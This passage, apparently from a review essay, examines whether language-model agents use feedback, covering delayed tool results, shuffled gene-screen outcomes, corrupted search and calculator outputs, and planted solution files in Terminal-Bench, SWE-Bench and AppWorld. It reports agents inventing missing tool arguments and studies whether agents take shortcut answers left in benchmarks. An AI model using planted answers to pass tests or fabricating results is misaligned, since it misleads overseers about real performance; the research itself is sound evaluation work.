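Prediction error on demonstrations is a poor way to settle the question. Park and Levine also rescaled a policy's inputs without changing the information in them. Success rates changed a great deal, but the error on demonstrations stayed almost the same. The error on states that the policy itself had reached was a better guide. They measured it by running the demonstration program from each of those states to get a new plan.

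In principle, closed-loop control can't be worse than open-loop control, because a closed-loop policy that remembers its plan can follow it unless an observation gives a good reason to depart from it. The robot policies that failed so badly had no such memory. They had to start afresh at every step from one or two frames, although they had learned from people who remembered their plans. So the success of chunks is a poor argument against feedback. It does show that reading every observation doesn't guarantee good control, and that how often a policy reads observations is weak evidence of how well it uses them.

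### Tool results that arrive late

A language-model agent faces a delay whenever a tool takes time to return a result. Its transcript then contains the last results it received and the calls it has made since, which together are the augmented state as text. To act well, the agent has to keep track of which calls are still pending and what depends on them.

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation. The model receives two or three unrelated tasks at once, each needing several calls in a fixed order. After a call, the environment replies that the result is not ready yet and delivers it some turns later. Meanwhile, the model can work on another task.

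An agent that goes ahead without the result of an earlier call is acting open-loop, but whether it fails depends on the task. In one task from the benchmark, the model has to fetch a user's posts, find the one about ethics and comment on it. The comment needs the post's number, which only the earlier result contains, so a model that doesn't wait for that result is bound to fail. In another task, the model turns the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into text and then tidies up that text. A model can succeed at this task without waiting, because the input to the second call is easy to guess before the first has returned.

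Shi and colleagues score the agents at three levels. At the step level, they check whether the model called the right functions with the right arguments. At the sub-task level, they check whether it made all the calls one task needs and left the environment in the right state. At the task level, they require every task in the set to succeed. They also report the Same-task Streak, the longest run of consecutive turns a model spends on one task, averaged over all samples. A short streak means the model switches tasks often.

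Of 19 models tested on 712 sets of tasks, GPT-4.1 did best, with 38.1% of sets fully correct. It completed 67.1% of the individual tasks. At that rate, about 36% of sets would be fully correct if successes were independent, so its low overall score mostly reflects the requirement that every task in a set be correct. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The effect of the delay is clearest for four models that also attempted the tasks with immediate results. Over all sets of two and three tasks, the share of fully correct sets fell from about 16% to 7% for GLM-4-9B, from 13% to 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 13% to 5% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 40% to 31% for Qwen2.5-72B. Shi and colleagues ran 12 models with delays of zero or one turn, chosen at random, and again with a constant delay of two turns, and all 12 scored lower with the longer delay. GPT-4.1 fell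 from 34.6% to 26.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 26.3% to 14.6%, while Qwen-Max lost less, from 34.4% to 30.8%.

The weaker models often made the next call in a task before the result it depended on had arrived, and sometimes made up the missing arguments. Some models forgot the tasks at the top of the list or used one task's tools for another. Switching between tasks often did not guarantee a high score. Several small models switched often and scored low, while DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed on one task for longer and still scored close to the best models.

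These scores depend on more than whether a model uses feedback. Shi and colleagues count a task as complete if the required calls appear among those the model made, so a model that correctly guesses an argument instead of waiting for it probably gets full credit. Their sample prompt also asks for one function call per reply and gives no format for waiting, so a model with calls pending in every task may have little choice but to go ahead too early. Unfamiliarity with the set-up also affected the scores. All five models they tested with one worked example in the prompt improved, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 1.3% to 6.7%.

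A more direct test would compare the model's next call in two copies of the same transcript, one with the tool's result and one with a message that the result is pending. If the call should depend on the result, but the model makes the same call with the same arguments in both copies, it is acting on what it assumed the tool would return.

A late result is easier to handle than a stale one. In *AsyncTool*, the environment announces that a result is pending, and the result is correct when it arrives. A stale result looks the same as a current one. Suppose an agent reads a file, works on something else for an hour while a colleague changes the file, and then edits it from the old copy in its transcript. The transcript may contain no sign of the change except the time. Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with locked files is similar, except that the agent received an announcement of every change.

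To test whether an agent notices the passage of time, one could take a transcript in which it has read a shared file, change only the timestamp of the latest message from one minute later to three hours later, and count how often it rereads the file before editing. The test also needs a file that nobody else can change, to identify agents that reread everything, since they would reread both files equally often.

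## Shuffling the outcomes of past actions

Permuted feedback tests whether an agent learns from the results of its earlier actions. The tester gives the agent a record in which every result is real but is paired with the wrong action. A delayed observation, by contrast, is still accurate for the moment it describes.

The best-known examples involve agents that choose biology experiments. Researchers switch off one gene in a cell and measure whether the cell changes in a particular way. If it does, the gene is called a hit. Genes in the same family often do related jobs, so a hit makes the rest of its family worth testing. Suppose an agent has tested two genes from family A and two from family B, and must choose whether to test A3 or B3 next.

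| Past action | True result | Shuffled result |
|---|---|---|
| Test gene A1 | Hit | Miss |
| Test gene A2 | Hit | Miss |
| Test gene B1 | Miss | Hit |
| Test gene B2 | Miss | Hit |

An agent that learns from results picks A3 after the true record and B3 after the shuffled one. An agent that ignores results picks the same gene both times, whether it relies on prior knowledge or on the list of genes it has already tested. Both records contain the same actions and the same number of hits, so a consistent difference in the next choice must come from which result is paired with each action.

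A random shuffle seldom reverses a short table this cleanly. Two hits can be placed among four genes in six ways. One is the original, one is the reversal, and the other four put one hit in each family, so the record favours neither. A shuffle is less likely to leave the original hits in place in a longer record. If 8 of 100 tested genes are hits, a random shuffle leaves an average of only 0.64 of them (8 × 8/100) still marked as hits.

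The test suits only tasks where past results should guide the next action. The position agent in the corridor needs only the latest cell number, so shuffling its earlier readings would not affect it, even though it relies entirely on feedback.

Researchers can also withhold the results and leave the agent with just the list of its past actions. If T, S and W are the scores with true, shuffled and withheld results, then

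T − S = (T − W) + (W − S)

The gap between performance with true results and with shuffled results combines the improvement from true results with a second term, which is mostly the harm from false results, since an agent that trusts its record will act on them. The gap can therefore be larger than the benefit of having feedback at all.

### Five gene datasets and no effect

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran this test on BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a language model reads the results so far and picks the next batch of genes to test. They used five datasets, each with stored measurements for more than 18,000 genes, so the program could look up results instead of running real experiments. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. In one condition, they shuffled both the measured values and the hit labels.

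The table averages their results over the five datasets, with five runs on each. Choosing genes at random found 30.3 hits on average.

| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three models did slightly better with shuffled results. True results led to more hits in only 6 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models chose genes from prior knowledge and did not adapt to feedback.

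The true results did contain useful information. Linear UCB found between 51 and 110 hits on the same datasets. This classical method fits a linear model to the results so far and favours candidates that look promising or uncertain.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides better evidence of reliance on prior knowledge than Qwen-2-7B does. Claude found far more hits than random choice when given true results, and it kept that advantage when the results were shuffled. Qwen-2-7B did no better than random choice even with true results, so there was no advantage for shuffling to remove.

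Gupta and colleagues describe their finding as applying to genes and molecules, but the shuffled comparison covers only genes. They left BioDiscoveryAgent out of the molecule tasks because it may propose molecules outside the library.

### Ten targets and a large effect

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* They used a dataset of microscope images of cells in which researchers had switched off one of about 8,000 genes. Each task was to find genes that affect one measurement of the images, such as the average brightness of a stain in the nucleus. The agent could test 100 genes in each of ten rounds. With ten measurements, eight conditions and ten runs of each combination, the study simulated 800 campaigns on stored data.

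The table gives the average number of hits. All the agents in it except random choice used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Agent | Hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Results withheld | 20.4 |
| Results shuffled within each round | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |
| True results, extra measurements and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The headline figures, a 53.4% increase in discoveries and a gap of 13.0 hits over shuffled results, are for the agent in the last row. That agent also received details of how recently tested genes had affected other measurements, and it kept a running list of hypotheses. The shuffled condition used the simpler agent, so the fair comparison is between that agent's 29.3 hits with real results and its 18.4 with shuffled ones, a gap of 10.9. The simpler agent found 44% more hits with results than without them.

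The gap was positive for all ten measurements, but it ranged from 3.5 to 30.6 hits, and two measurements accounted for nearly half of the total. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when hits cluster in gene families.

On two of the ten measurements, the agent found fewer hits with shuffled results than with no results. The average fell from 19.7 to 13.5 on one and from 12.8 to 7.6 on the other. An agent that ignored its results should not do worse with false ones, unless the longer prompt distracted it. Wainrib and colleagues attribute the harm to the agent pursuing relatives of genes that were falsely marked as hits. Over all ten measurements, the drop of 2.0 hits was not statistically significant.

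A run that they describe in detail shows how the agent used true results. After a hit on the gene TAF1 in the first round, the agent tested 14 more TAF genes in the second and found one more hit. Hits on TRIM28 and MDM2 in the sixth round led it to test genes involved in breaking down proteins, and it found six hits among them in the seventh.

The shuffle left some information intact, because Wainrib and colleagues mixed labels only within a round. The agent could still see that a round with six hits had gone better than a round with none. If it had devoted most of the better round to one type of gene, the total was evidence that genes of that type were more likely to be hits. The comparison may therefore slightly understate how much the agent depended on its results.

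Although they ran 800 campaigns, their p-value of 0.003 comes from comparing only ten pairs of averages, because they first averaged the runs on each measurement. This is the right approach, since repeated runs on one measurement are not independent tests of the claim. With ten pairs, the lowest p-value this test can give before correction is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The result shows that the effect was consistent across these measurements, but all ten come from the same images of the same cells.

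### Withholding the labels

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) returned to the dispute with a larger collection of CRISPR screens, which are gene-editing experiments. They tested agents on 20 screens, each with 18,000 to 22,000 genes, and the agents picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds. They deleted the hit labels instead of shuffling the results, and kept the list of genes the model had already picked.

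They report an enrichment factor, which is the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random choice. Deleting the labels lowered it from 4.00 to 3.65 for GLM-5.1 and from 4.71 to 4.38 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The other language models they tested this way also did worse without labels. So the models did use their results, but without them GLM-5.1 and Gemini-3.1-Pro kept about nine-tenths of their advantage over random choice.

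The benchmark favours prior knowledge in two ways. Edwards and colleagues included only screens whose results a language model could already predict reasonably well from the description. The screens also come from studies published in 2022 and 2023, which may have been covered in the models' training data. Wainrib and colleagues raise the same concern about their own public dataset. A model that has memorised the results needs feedback less, so both studies may understate how much feedback would help in a new experiment.

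### Why the studies disagree

| | Gupta and colleagues | Wainrib and colleagues | Edwards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 datasets | 10 measurements from one dataset | 20 screens |
| Genes to choose from | Over 18,000 | About 8,000 | 18,000 to 22,000 |
| Rounds × genes | 5 × 128 | 10 × 100 | 10 × 100 |
| Model compared here | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
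| Gain over shuffled results | −2% | 59% | Not tested |
| Gain over withheld results | Not tested | 44% | 8% |

Wainrib and colleagues offer three explanations for the disagreement: their model was more capable, their data had more structure to learn, and more runs gave them greater statistical power.

Low statistical power can't explain much of it. Gupta and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied, but suppose the standard deviation was as high as 10 hits. The difference between true and shuffled results, averaged over five datasets with five runs per condition, would then have a standard error of about 3 hits. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain of 59% would have been about 32 hits, which is far too many to miss. A gain of 8%, like the one for Gemini-3.1-Pro, would have been about four hits, which could easily be missed. The data therefore rule out a large benefit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet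 on those tasks, but not a small one.

The length of the runs probably matters more. An agent always chooses its first batch without any results, and that batch makes up a fifth of all tests in a five-round run and a tenth in a ten-round run. Wainrib and colleagues also found that the benefit of feedback grew over the rounds. Their agent tested about an eighth of the available genes, while BioDiscoveryAgent tested less than 4%.

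Another difference, which Wainrib and colleagues do not list among their explanations, is that their software did part of the learning for the model. After each round, it took the first letters of every successful gene's name, counted how often each prefix occurred, and put the five most common ones in the prompt. The model was instructed to look for genes with similar names. In the four-gene example, this amounts to telling the agent "family A: 2 hits". The model still had to use the hint to choose genes, but it did not have to find the pattern in a long list by itself. The experiment can't separate the software's contribution from the model's because it has no condition with true results but without the hint.

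Gupta and colleagues print a full run of their own method, LLMNN, that shows how much the surrounding software can do. In LLMNN, the model names five genes and the software tests the genes most similar to them. The first round found 13 hits, which the model miscounted as 11. The model then named the first five genes on the list of hits, in the order listed. The software tested their neighbours and found more than 50 new hits. The system used its results well, though the model had done little more than copy the top of a list. Shuffling the results would probably have hurt this system badly, and a tester who saw only the scores might have credited the model with using the feedback.

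### Is there a capability threshold?

Wainrib and colleagues suggest that models learn from experimental results only once they are capable enough. They base this on comparing two versions of Claude. Results raised Sonnet 4.5's average from 20.1 hits to 21.8, which was not a significant change. (The abstract gives the gain as 0.8 rather than 1.7.) Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 20.4 to 29.3 with results.

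Much of this difference may have arisen because Sonnet 4.5, when it had results in its prompt, often proposed genes that were not on the list it had to choose from. These were real genes, usually from sensible families, but they were not in the dataset, so the software filled their places with random genes. They made up 45% of Sonnet 4.5's proposals, compared with 9% of Sonnet 4.6's. For Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth.

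A rough calculation suggests how much the random tests lowered Sonnet 4.5's score. Random choice finds a hit in about 1.1% of tests. If about 450 of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 tests were random, they would have produced about 5 of its 21.8 hits. The remaining 17 or so came from about 550 genes that the model chose itself, a success rate of 3.1%. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives about 28 hits from 910 genes, which is also 3.1%. Sonnet 4.6's result is more impressive, because hits become harder to find as a search goes on and it kept up that rate over more genes. Still, Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more from its results than its score suggests and then wasted much of what it learned.

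Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that an upgrade changes many abilities at once. They did not run the shuffled condition with Sonnet 4.5, so nobody knows whether false results would have misled it.

The results from Edwards and colleagues also fit poorly with a simple threshold. Gemini-3.1-Pro is a frontier model, but it gained only 8% from its labels, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.6 on the other task. Either the threshold differs between tasks, or the benefit depends heavily on the data and the software around the model. Running the same few models on both sets of tasks, with and without the prefix hint, would help decide between these explanations.

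General ability is not necessary for using results well. Edwards and colleagues trained AssayFormer, a Transformer with about 4 million parameters, on 1,349 older screens. In the last stage of training, they rewarded each batch with

reward = (hits in the batch chosen with the results so far) − (hits in a batch chosen without them)

The second batch came from a frozen copy of the model that was given no history. A policy that only learned which genes are often hits would gain little from this reward, because the frozen copy had learned that too. In this stage, AssayFormer's enrichment factor rose from 3.83 to 4.83, slightly above Gemini-3.1-Pro's. It reached only 4.29 when the reward was the final enrichment factor itself.

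In one screen, AssayFormer had tested 300 genes and found 24 hits. Its next batch contained 11 hits when it had the labels and 7 when it did not. Its benchmark score also reflects what it learned from the older screens, so comparing it with language models does not isolate the effect of feedback. The best result, 5.67, came from having Gemini-3.1-Pro choose the first three batches, when prior knowledge matters most, and AssayFormer choose the other seven.

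### Same score, different choices

All of these studies rely mainly on the number of hits, which can stay the same even when the agent's choices change completely. Suppose families A and B each have 1,000 untested genes, and 5% of the genes in each are hits. The agent tests 100 genes from A when it sees the true record and 100 from B when it sees the shuffled one. It finds about five hits either way, even though it followed the results it was shown both times and the two batches share no genes.

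Something like this may have happened in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. On one dataset, Qwen-2-7B found 26.0 hits with true results and 35.4 with shuffled ones, compared with 34.6 for random choice. If the gap between true and shuffled results is more than noise, the true results affected the model's choices and made them worse. Researchers miss this kind of response when they average over datasets and look only for an improvement.

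Comparing the batches themselves would reveal it. One measure of the overlap between batches X and Y is

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

which is the number of genes in both batches divided by the number in at least one. As in the test of deleted reasoning by Zeng, Lu and colleagues, the tester also needs a baseline, here the overlap between repeated runs on the true record. Suppose two such runs share 60 of their 100 genes, which gives J = 60/140 ≈ 0.43, while runs on the true and shuffled records share only 20, which gives J = 20/180 ≈ 0.11. If that difference holds up over many repeats, the results influenced the agent's choices, even if it found the same number of hits in every run.

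### Separating the results from the way they are written

In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) measured an agent's choices directly. The agent, based on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tunes the training of a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids move. The network already works for one physical setting, and the agent has 20 attempts to adapt it to another. In each attempt, the agent sets 12 training options, such as the learning rate and the type of loss. The software then trains a fresh copy of the network and reports that copy's error.

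The agent's first choice, made before it had received any results, typically beat about 92% of randomly chosen settings. After 20 attempts, the agent had beaten random search in all 36 comparisons. We can't tell from these final scores how much the agent learned, because it started so well that it might have finished ahead even if it had ignored every result.

Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore went back to decisions in the logs, edited the record that the agent had received, and asked it to make just the next choice again. They compared three versions:

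- In the reassigned version, the past settings and the errors stay the same, but the errors belong to different settings.
- In the notation version, every error stays with its own settings, but the prompt gives it in another format, such as 1.29e-2 instead of 0.0129.
- In the resampled version, the prompt is unchanged.

The resampled version measures how much the agent's choice varies by chance. The notation version measures how much it varies when the text changes but the information doesn't. Without these controls, a tester could mistake randomness, or a reaction to unfamiliar text, for a response to feedback.

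They measured how far each new choice a′ was from the logged choice a:

d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (sum of the differences in the numeric settings + number of other settings that differ)

Eight of the settings are numeric, and the formula rescales each to between 0 and 1. Each of the other four is chosen from a short list. If a′ differs from a only in its type of loss, the distance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

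Reassigning the errors moved the next choice 0.085 further than changing the notation did, a difference of about one setting from a list. The effect was positive in all 18 searches examined. The notation change had no measurable effect compared with resampling, even though it altered more characters in the prompt than reassignment did. The agent was therefore responding to which settings had produced which errors.

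The table shows how often the four list settings differed from the logged choice.

| Setting | Same prompt | New notation | Reassigned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps predicted in training | 14.4% | 11.1% | 49.6% |
| Type of loss | 15.9% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 14.1% | 13.3% | 25.9% |
| Optimiser | 6.3% | 7.0% | 7.8% |

The agent kept the same optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network) almost regardless of the results. Someone who tested only the choice of optimiser would have concluded that the agent ignored its feedback.

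The prompt also includes details of each training run, such as how the loss fell over time. Reassigning only the errors may make these details contradict the error next to them, and the agent might react to the contradiction. Chan and Mora Jimenez checked this by moving each error together with its details. Compared with resampling, the effect was still 0.080. In a second set of tasks, where the network had to adapt to a different equation, it was 0.054, down from 0.083 when only the errors moved. Contradictions may explain part of the effect in those tasks, but not all of it.

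This evidence is stronger than a change in the final score, but it answers a narrower question. It comes from one model and two simple equations. They report a p-value of 1/64, which is the smallest their test could give because it treated the six adaptation tasks as the independent units. They also never continued a search after editing the record, so they can't say whether the agent's response was sensible or helped it find better settings.

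Measuring direction as well as distance, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with locked files, would help show whether the agent's response was sensible. When shuffling moves the lowest error from one group of settings to another, a sensible agent's next choice should usually move towards the group that now appears best.

### Greediness and frequency bias

Moving towards the best result so far is not always a good use of feedback either. A greedy agent always picks the option with the best record and never tries one it knows little about. It responds to its results, so it will change its choice when a shuffle changes which option looks best, but it may still miss a better option because it never gathers evidence about the others.

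The run that Wainrib and colleagues describe in detail contains a possible example. The agent had found one hit among nine genes from the UBE2 family. In the last round it tested 19 more and found none. It also tested 18 genes from the PPP family, which had produced three hits in its first five tests, and again found none. The agent was following its results closely, perhaps too closely, but its prompt told it to look for relatives of successful genes, and few promising genes may have remained by then.

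Edwards and colleagues measured how broadly each agent searched by the effective number of biological pathways its choices covered. Within a screen, random choice covered about 57. GLM-5.1 covered 33.4 without labels and 30.8 with them, while Gemini-3.1-Pro covered 34.3 and 34.6. Both models searched much more narrowly than random choice, but most of this narrowness came from prior knowledge, since it appeared even when the models had no results to follow.

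Frequency bias is a different fault, in which an agent prefers the action that occurs most often in its history, whatever the results were. Language models' tendency to copy may be one cause.

Simple repeated choices make it easy to tell whether an agent relies on feedback or on its own action history. Suppose an agent can press button A, B or C. It has pressed A six times and won once, pressed B twice and won both times, and never pressed C. A greedy agent presses B because it has won every time, while an agent with frequency bias presses A because it has pressed A most often. An agent that explores untested options might try C.

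Shuffling these eight results is a weak test of greediness. There are 56 ways to place the three wins among the eight presses, and B still has the higher success rate in 36 of them. A greedy agent therefore presses B again in 64% of shuffles and may appear to ignore its results. A better test reassigns the wins so that A has the higher success rate, for example by giving A all three. The greedy agent then switches to A, while the agent with frequency bias presses A however the wins are assigned.

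Shuffling cannot distinguish an agent with frequency bias from one that simply liked A from the beginning, because it leaves the number of presses unchanged. To tell them apart, the tester has to change that number. If the record shows 24 presses of A with four wins, A's success rate is still one in six, but there is now much more evidence that A is a poor choice. An agent that learns from results should become less likely to press A, and one with a fixed preference should be unaffected. Only an agent with frequency bias should become more likely to press it.

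## Changing what tools return

In the shuffling tests, every result was real but was paired with the wrong action. A tester can also leave the agent's actions alone and change what its tools return, for example by having a search return an irrelevant page, a calculator return a wrong sum, or a file listing include the answer to the task. An agent that relied only on its action history would act the same way in every case. Language-model agents react strongly to some of these changes and hardly at all to others.

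### False results and missing results

Comparing true and false search results, like shuffling results, doesn't show whether the agent would do better with none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, therefore ran the same agent in three conditions, with the same prompt and settings. The agent had up to eight steps to search a Wikipedia-like collection and give an answer. In the clean condition, searches returned the requested text. In the no-feedback condition, searches returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on what the model had learned in training. In the corrupted condition, searches returned off-target paragraphs.

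HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one page, and its F1 score (0 to 100) measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true, and the score is the percentage of correct labels.

| Task | Model | Clean | No feedback | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
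| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

False results were worse than none in all six comparisons. How often a tool can mislead before it stops being worth having depends on the three scores. Call them C, N and F, and suppose that a share q of runs gets only false results and the rest only true ones. The tool is worth having as long as

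q < (C − N) / (C − F)

On HotpotQA, this limit is 93% for Llama-3.1-8B, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o can answer many of the questions without searching, so it gains less from searching and loses more when the search results are misleading.

Repeated false results caused the damage. When only its first search returned a false page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score without feedback. When every search returned a wrong page on a related topic, it scored 9.5, so false text can do harm without being obviously irrelevant. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to this model. That is hard to reconcile with the score of 39.1, unless an off-target paragraph at the start does much more harm than a related page.

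They attribute the loss to too much trust in tools, but part of it may have come from GPT-4o running out of steps before it could answer. It used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps in the corrupted condition, and an agent that believed the false pages would have had little reason to keep searching. The FEVER scores also suggest that it often failed to answer, since guessing among a few possible labels would have scored much higher than 3.1% or 11.0%.

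A small test with a calculator is better evidence of misplaced trust. Qwen2.5-7B attempted 100 school mathematics problems and solved 83% with a true calculator, 52% without results and 14% with a false calculator. The false calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong answer each time the agent repeated a calculation. The agent must have accepted wrong results on many problems that it could have solved by itself.

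Simple remedies helped only a little. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised its HotpotQA score by 1.4 to 5.7 points. A stricter remedy drew two results for each search and passed one on only if the two overlapped enough. Otherwise, it reported no results. It let no false results through, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. Zhang, Wan and colleagues argue that filtering helps only if the agent has something to fall back on. Llama-3.1-8B had almost nothing, as it scored only 2.9 without feedback.

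Their most striking evidence for this comes from a test with 70% of results corrupted. The check raised success by 50 percentage points on questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without feedback and lowered it by 5 on the rest. But at that level of corruption the check rejected more than 90% of results, so the model was working almost without feedback, which is the condition they had used to sort the questions. When they sorted the questions by a separate test of what the model knew, the results still supported the argument, but the effect was smaller. The check raised success by 27 points on the easier questions and lowered it by 1 on the others.

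Qwen2.5-7B used more words expressing doubt in failed runs than in successful ones. A model can write that a result looks uncertain and still act on it.

### One false result in a successful run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a milder test. It started from runs where an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a version changed in one of six ways, then let the agent continue from there with unaltered outputs. They did this 3,175 times with three models.

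The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, nearly two-thirds of the recoveries, it did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually failed to notice when well-written evidence was wrong.

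The high recovery rate is consistent with the 39.1 that Qwen2.5-7B scored after one false page, but it's weaker evidence that the models revised a belief. Suppose the false output gives the wrong birthplace for a film director, and the agent's next planned step is to open the director's page, where it finds the right one. The agent ends up with the correct answer whether or not it compared the two birthplaces. It might also have already known the right one, since GPT-4o scored 52.7 on this kind of question without any feedback. Choosing only runs that had already succeeded makes both explanations more likely.

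An agent's silence about a false claim is also ambiguous, because the agent can drop the claim without saying so. To help resolve this, researchers could compare the agent's next few tool calls after the false output with those after the original output. If the agent goes back to check the claim only when it is false, it has reacted to the false claim, regardless of what it writes.

Testers may need to follow a run for more than one call after changing what a tool returns. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared altered and unaltered runs of agents solving scientific problems. The effects of a change could stay hidden for several turns, until the agent reused the affected information.

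### An answer in plain sight

The opposite test is to add something useful that the agent wasn't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench (jobs at a computer's command line) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle messages, calendars and payments through simulated apps, it was an extra command whose help text included the phrase "returns the complete solution to this task".

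A solution counted as seen if its name or description appeared in the agent's transcript, and as used if the agent then ran any command that referred to it, even just to read it. The table gives the share of runs in which each happened.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, seen / used | SWE-Bench, seen / used | AppWorld, seen / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
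| Command A, further trained on command-line tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench. The Terminal-Bench prompt included an instruction to investigate every file the agents found. Under a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs.

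The same agent could behave differently on another attempt. Over ten attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of tasks. Sampling temperature made almost no difference to these rates.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it had a larger reasoning budget. Among runs in which the model saw the solution, it used the solution in 18% with a low budget, 37% with a medium one and 46% with a high one. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every budget.

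Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool, in addition to the command line, made them less likely to use the solution. In one of the two software frameworks tested on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution fell from 16.0% to 8.4%, while its success rate on the original tasks rose from 5.8% to 50.8%. Engländer and colleagues claim that the configurations that produce the most curiosity also perform best on the original tasks. That holds for the prompts they compared, but the editing tool is a clear exception.

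Training had mixed effects on how often agents used the planted solution. The researchers trained Command A further on either AppWorld tasks or a broader set of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the version trained only on AppWorld solved more tasks at the first attempt than the command-line version (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). On SWE-Bench, however, a version trained on software repairs used the solution more often than the command-line version (21.5% against 14.8%), though this comparison rests on a single training run. The researchers suspect that agents learn to overlook surprises because the tool outputs in their training examples always fit the expert's plan. They tried three ways of correcting this through training, including one that removed files partway through a task and later put them back, but none made agents use the planted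 solution more often.

### Ignoring the answer or declining it

Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents are "open-loop sequence generators" that use the environment only to fetch information they expect. These claims contradict each other by the definition used here, because an agent that acts on information it fetched is not open-loop. For example, an agent that opens an unfamiliar file, finds the faulty line and edits it has based its edit on what it observed. gpt-oss-120b could hardly have repaired nearly half of the SWE-Bench faults by following a fixed sequence. The HotpotQA scores also collapsed when the search results changed, which would not happen to an open-loop agent. These agents are better described as responding to the information they request but often missing information they didn't request.

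An agent may leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating. A person who found the answer key during an exam ought to leave it alone too. If so, the low rates of use would be a sign of good conduct.

Some of the evidence counts against this. GLM-4.7, acting as judge, read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting of the solution, in runs where they never used it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution at all in 50.0% of these runs, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 44.6%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9%. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7 as the agent didn't mention it in 99.6%. The judge found no run in which an agent suspected a trap. But it had no category for an agent that thought using the solution was improper, and an agent can decline without writing down why, so the 44.6% could include such cases.

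Two other results help more in telling inattention from scruples about using the solution. When the researchers put the solution in README.md, which nobody would think it improper to open, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. When they asked the agent, as it first saw the solution, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%. That request drew attention to the observation without giving permission to use it. An explicit instruction to run the file raised use to 95%, but this result doesn't separate the two explanations, because the instruction removes both inattention and scruples.

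So inattention probably explains more of the gap than scruples do, at least in these models. A cleaner test would plant clearly legitimate information, such as a colleague's note that the database has moved to a new address. If an agent kept calling the old address after reading the note, scruples would not explain it.

### A puzzle that false reports made easier

In the experiments described so far, false information hurt agents' performance, and agents failed to use useful information. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) reports a case in which false information helped. The puzzle is a wooden panel with four moving parts, each with two positions. Some parts block others, and the agent has to work out how by trying them. Its goal is to move one particular part within 20 actions.

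In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 model directed a robot arm to solve a puzzle, with ten trials for each of three kinds of observation: ordinary camera images, images that included depth, and an exact written description of every part's position. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with each kind. It needed more steps to reach that rate with the exact description (15) than with ordinary images (11), even though it misread the outcome of an action much less often with the description (4.9% against 21.7%).

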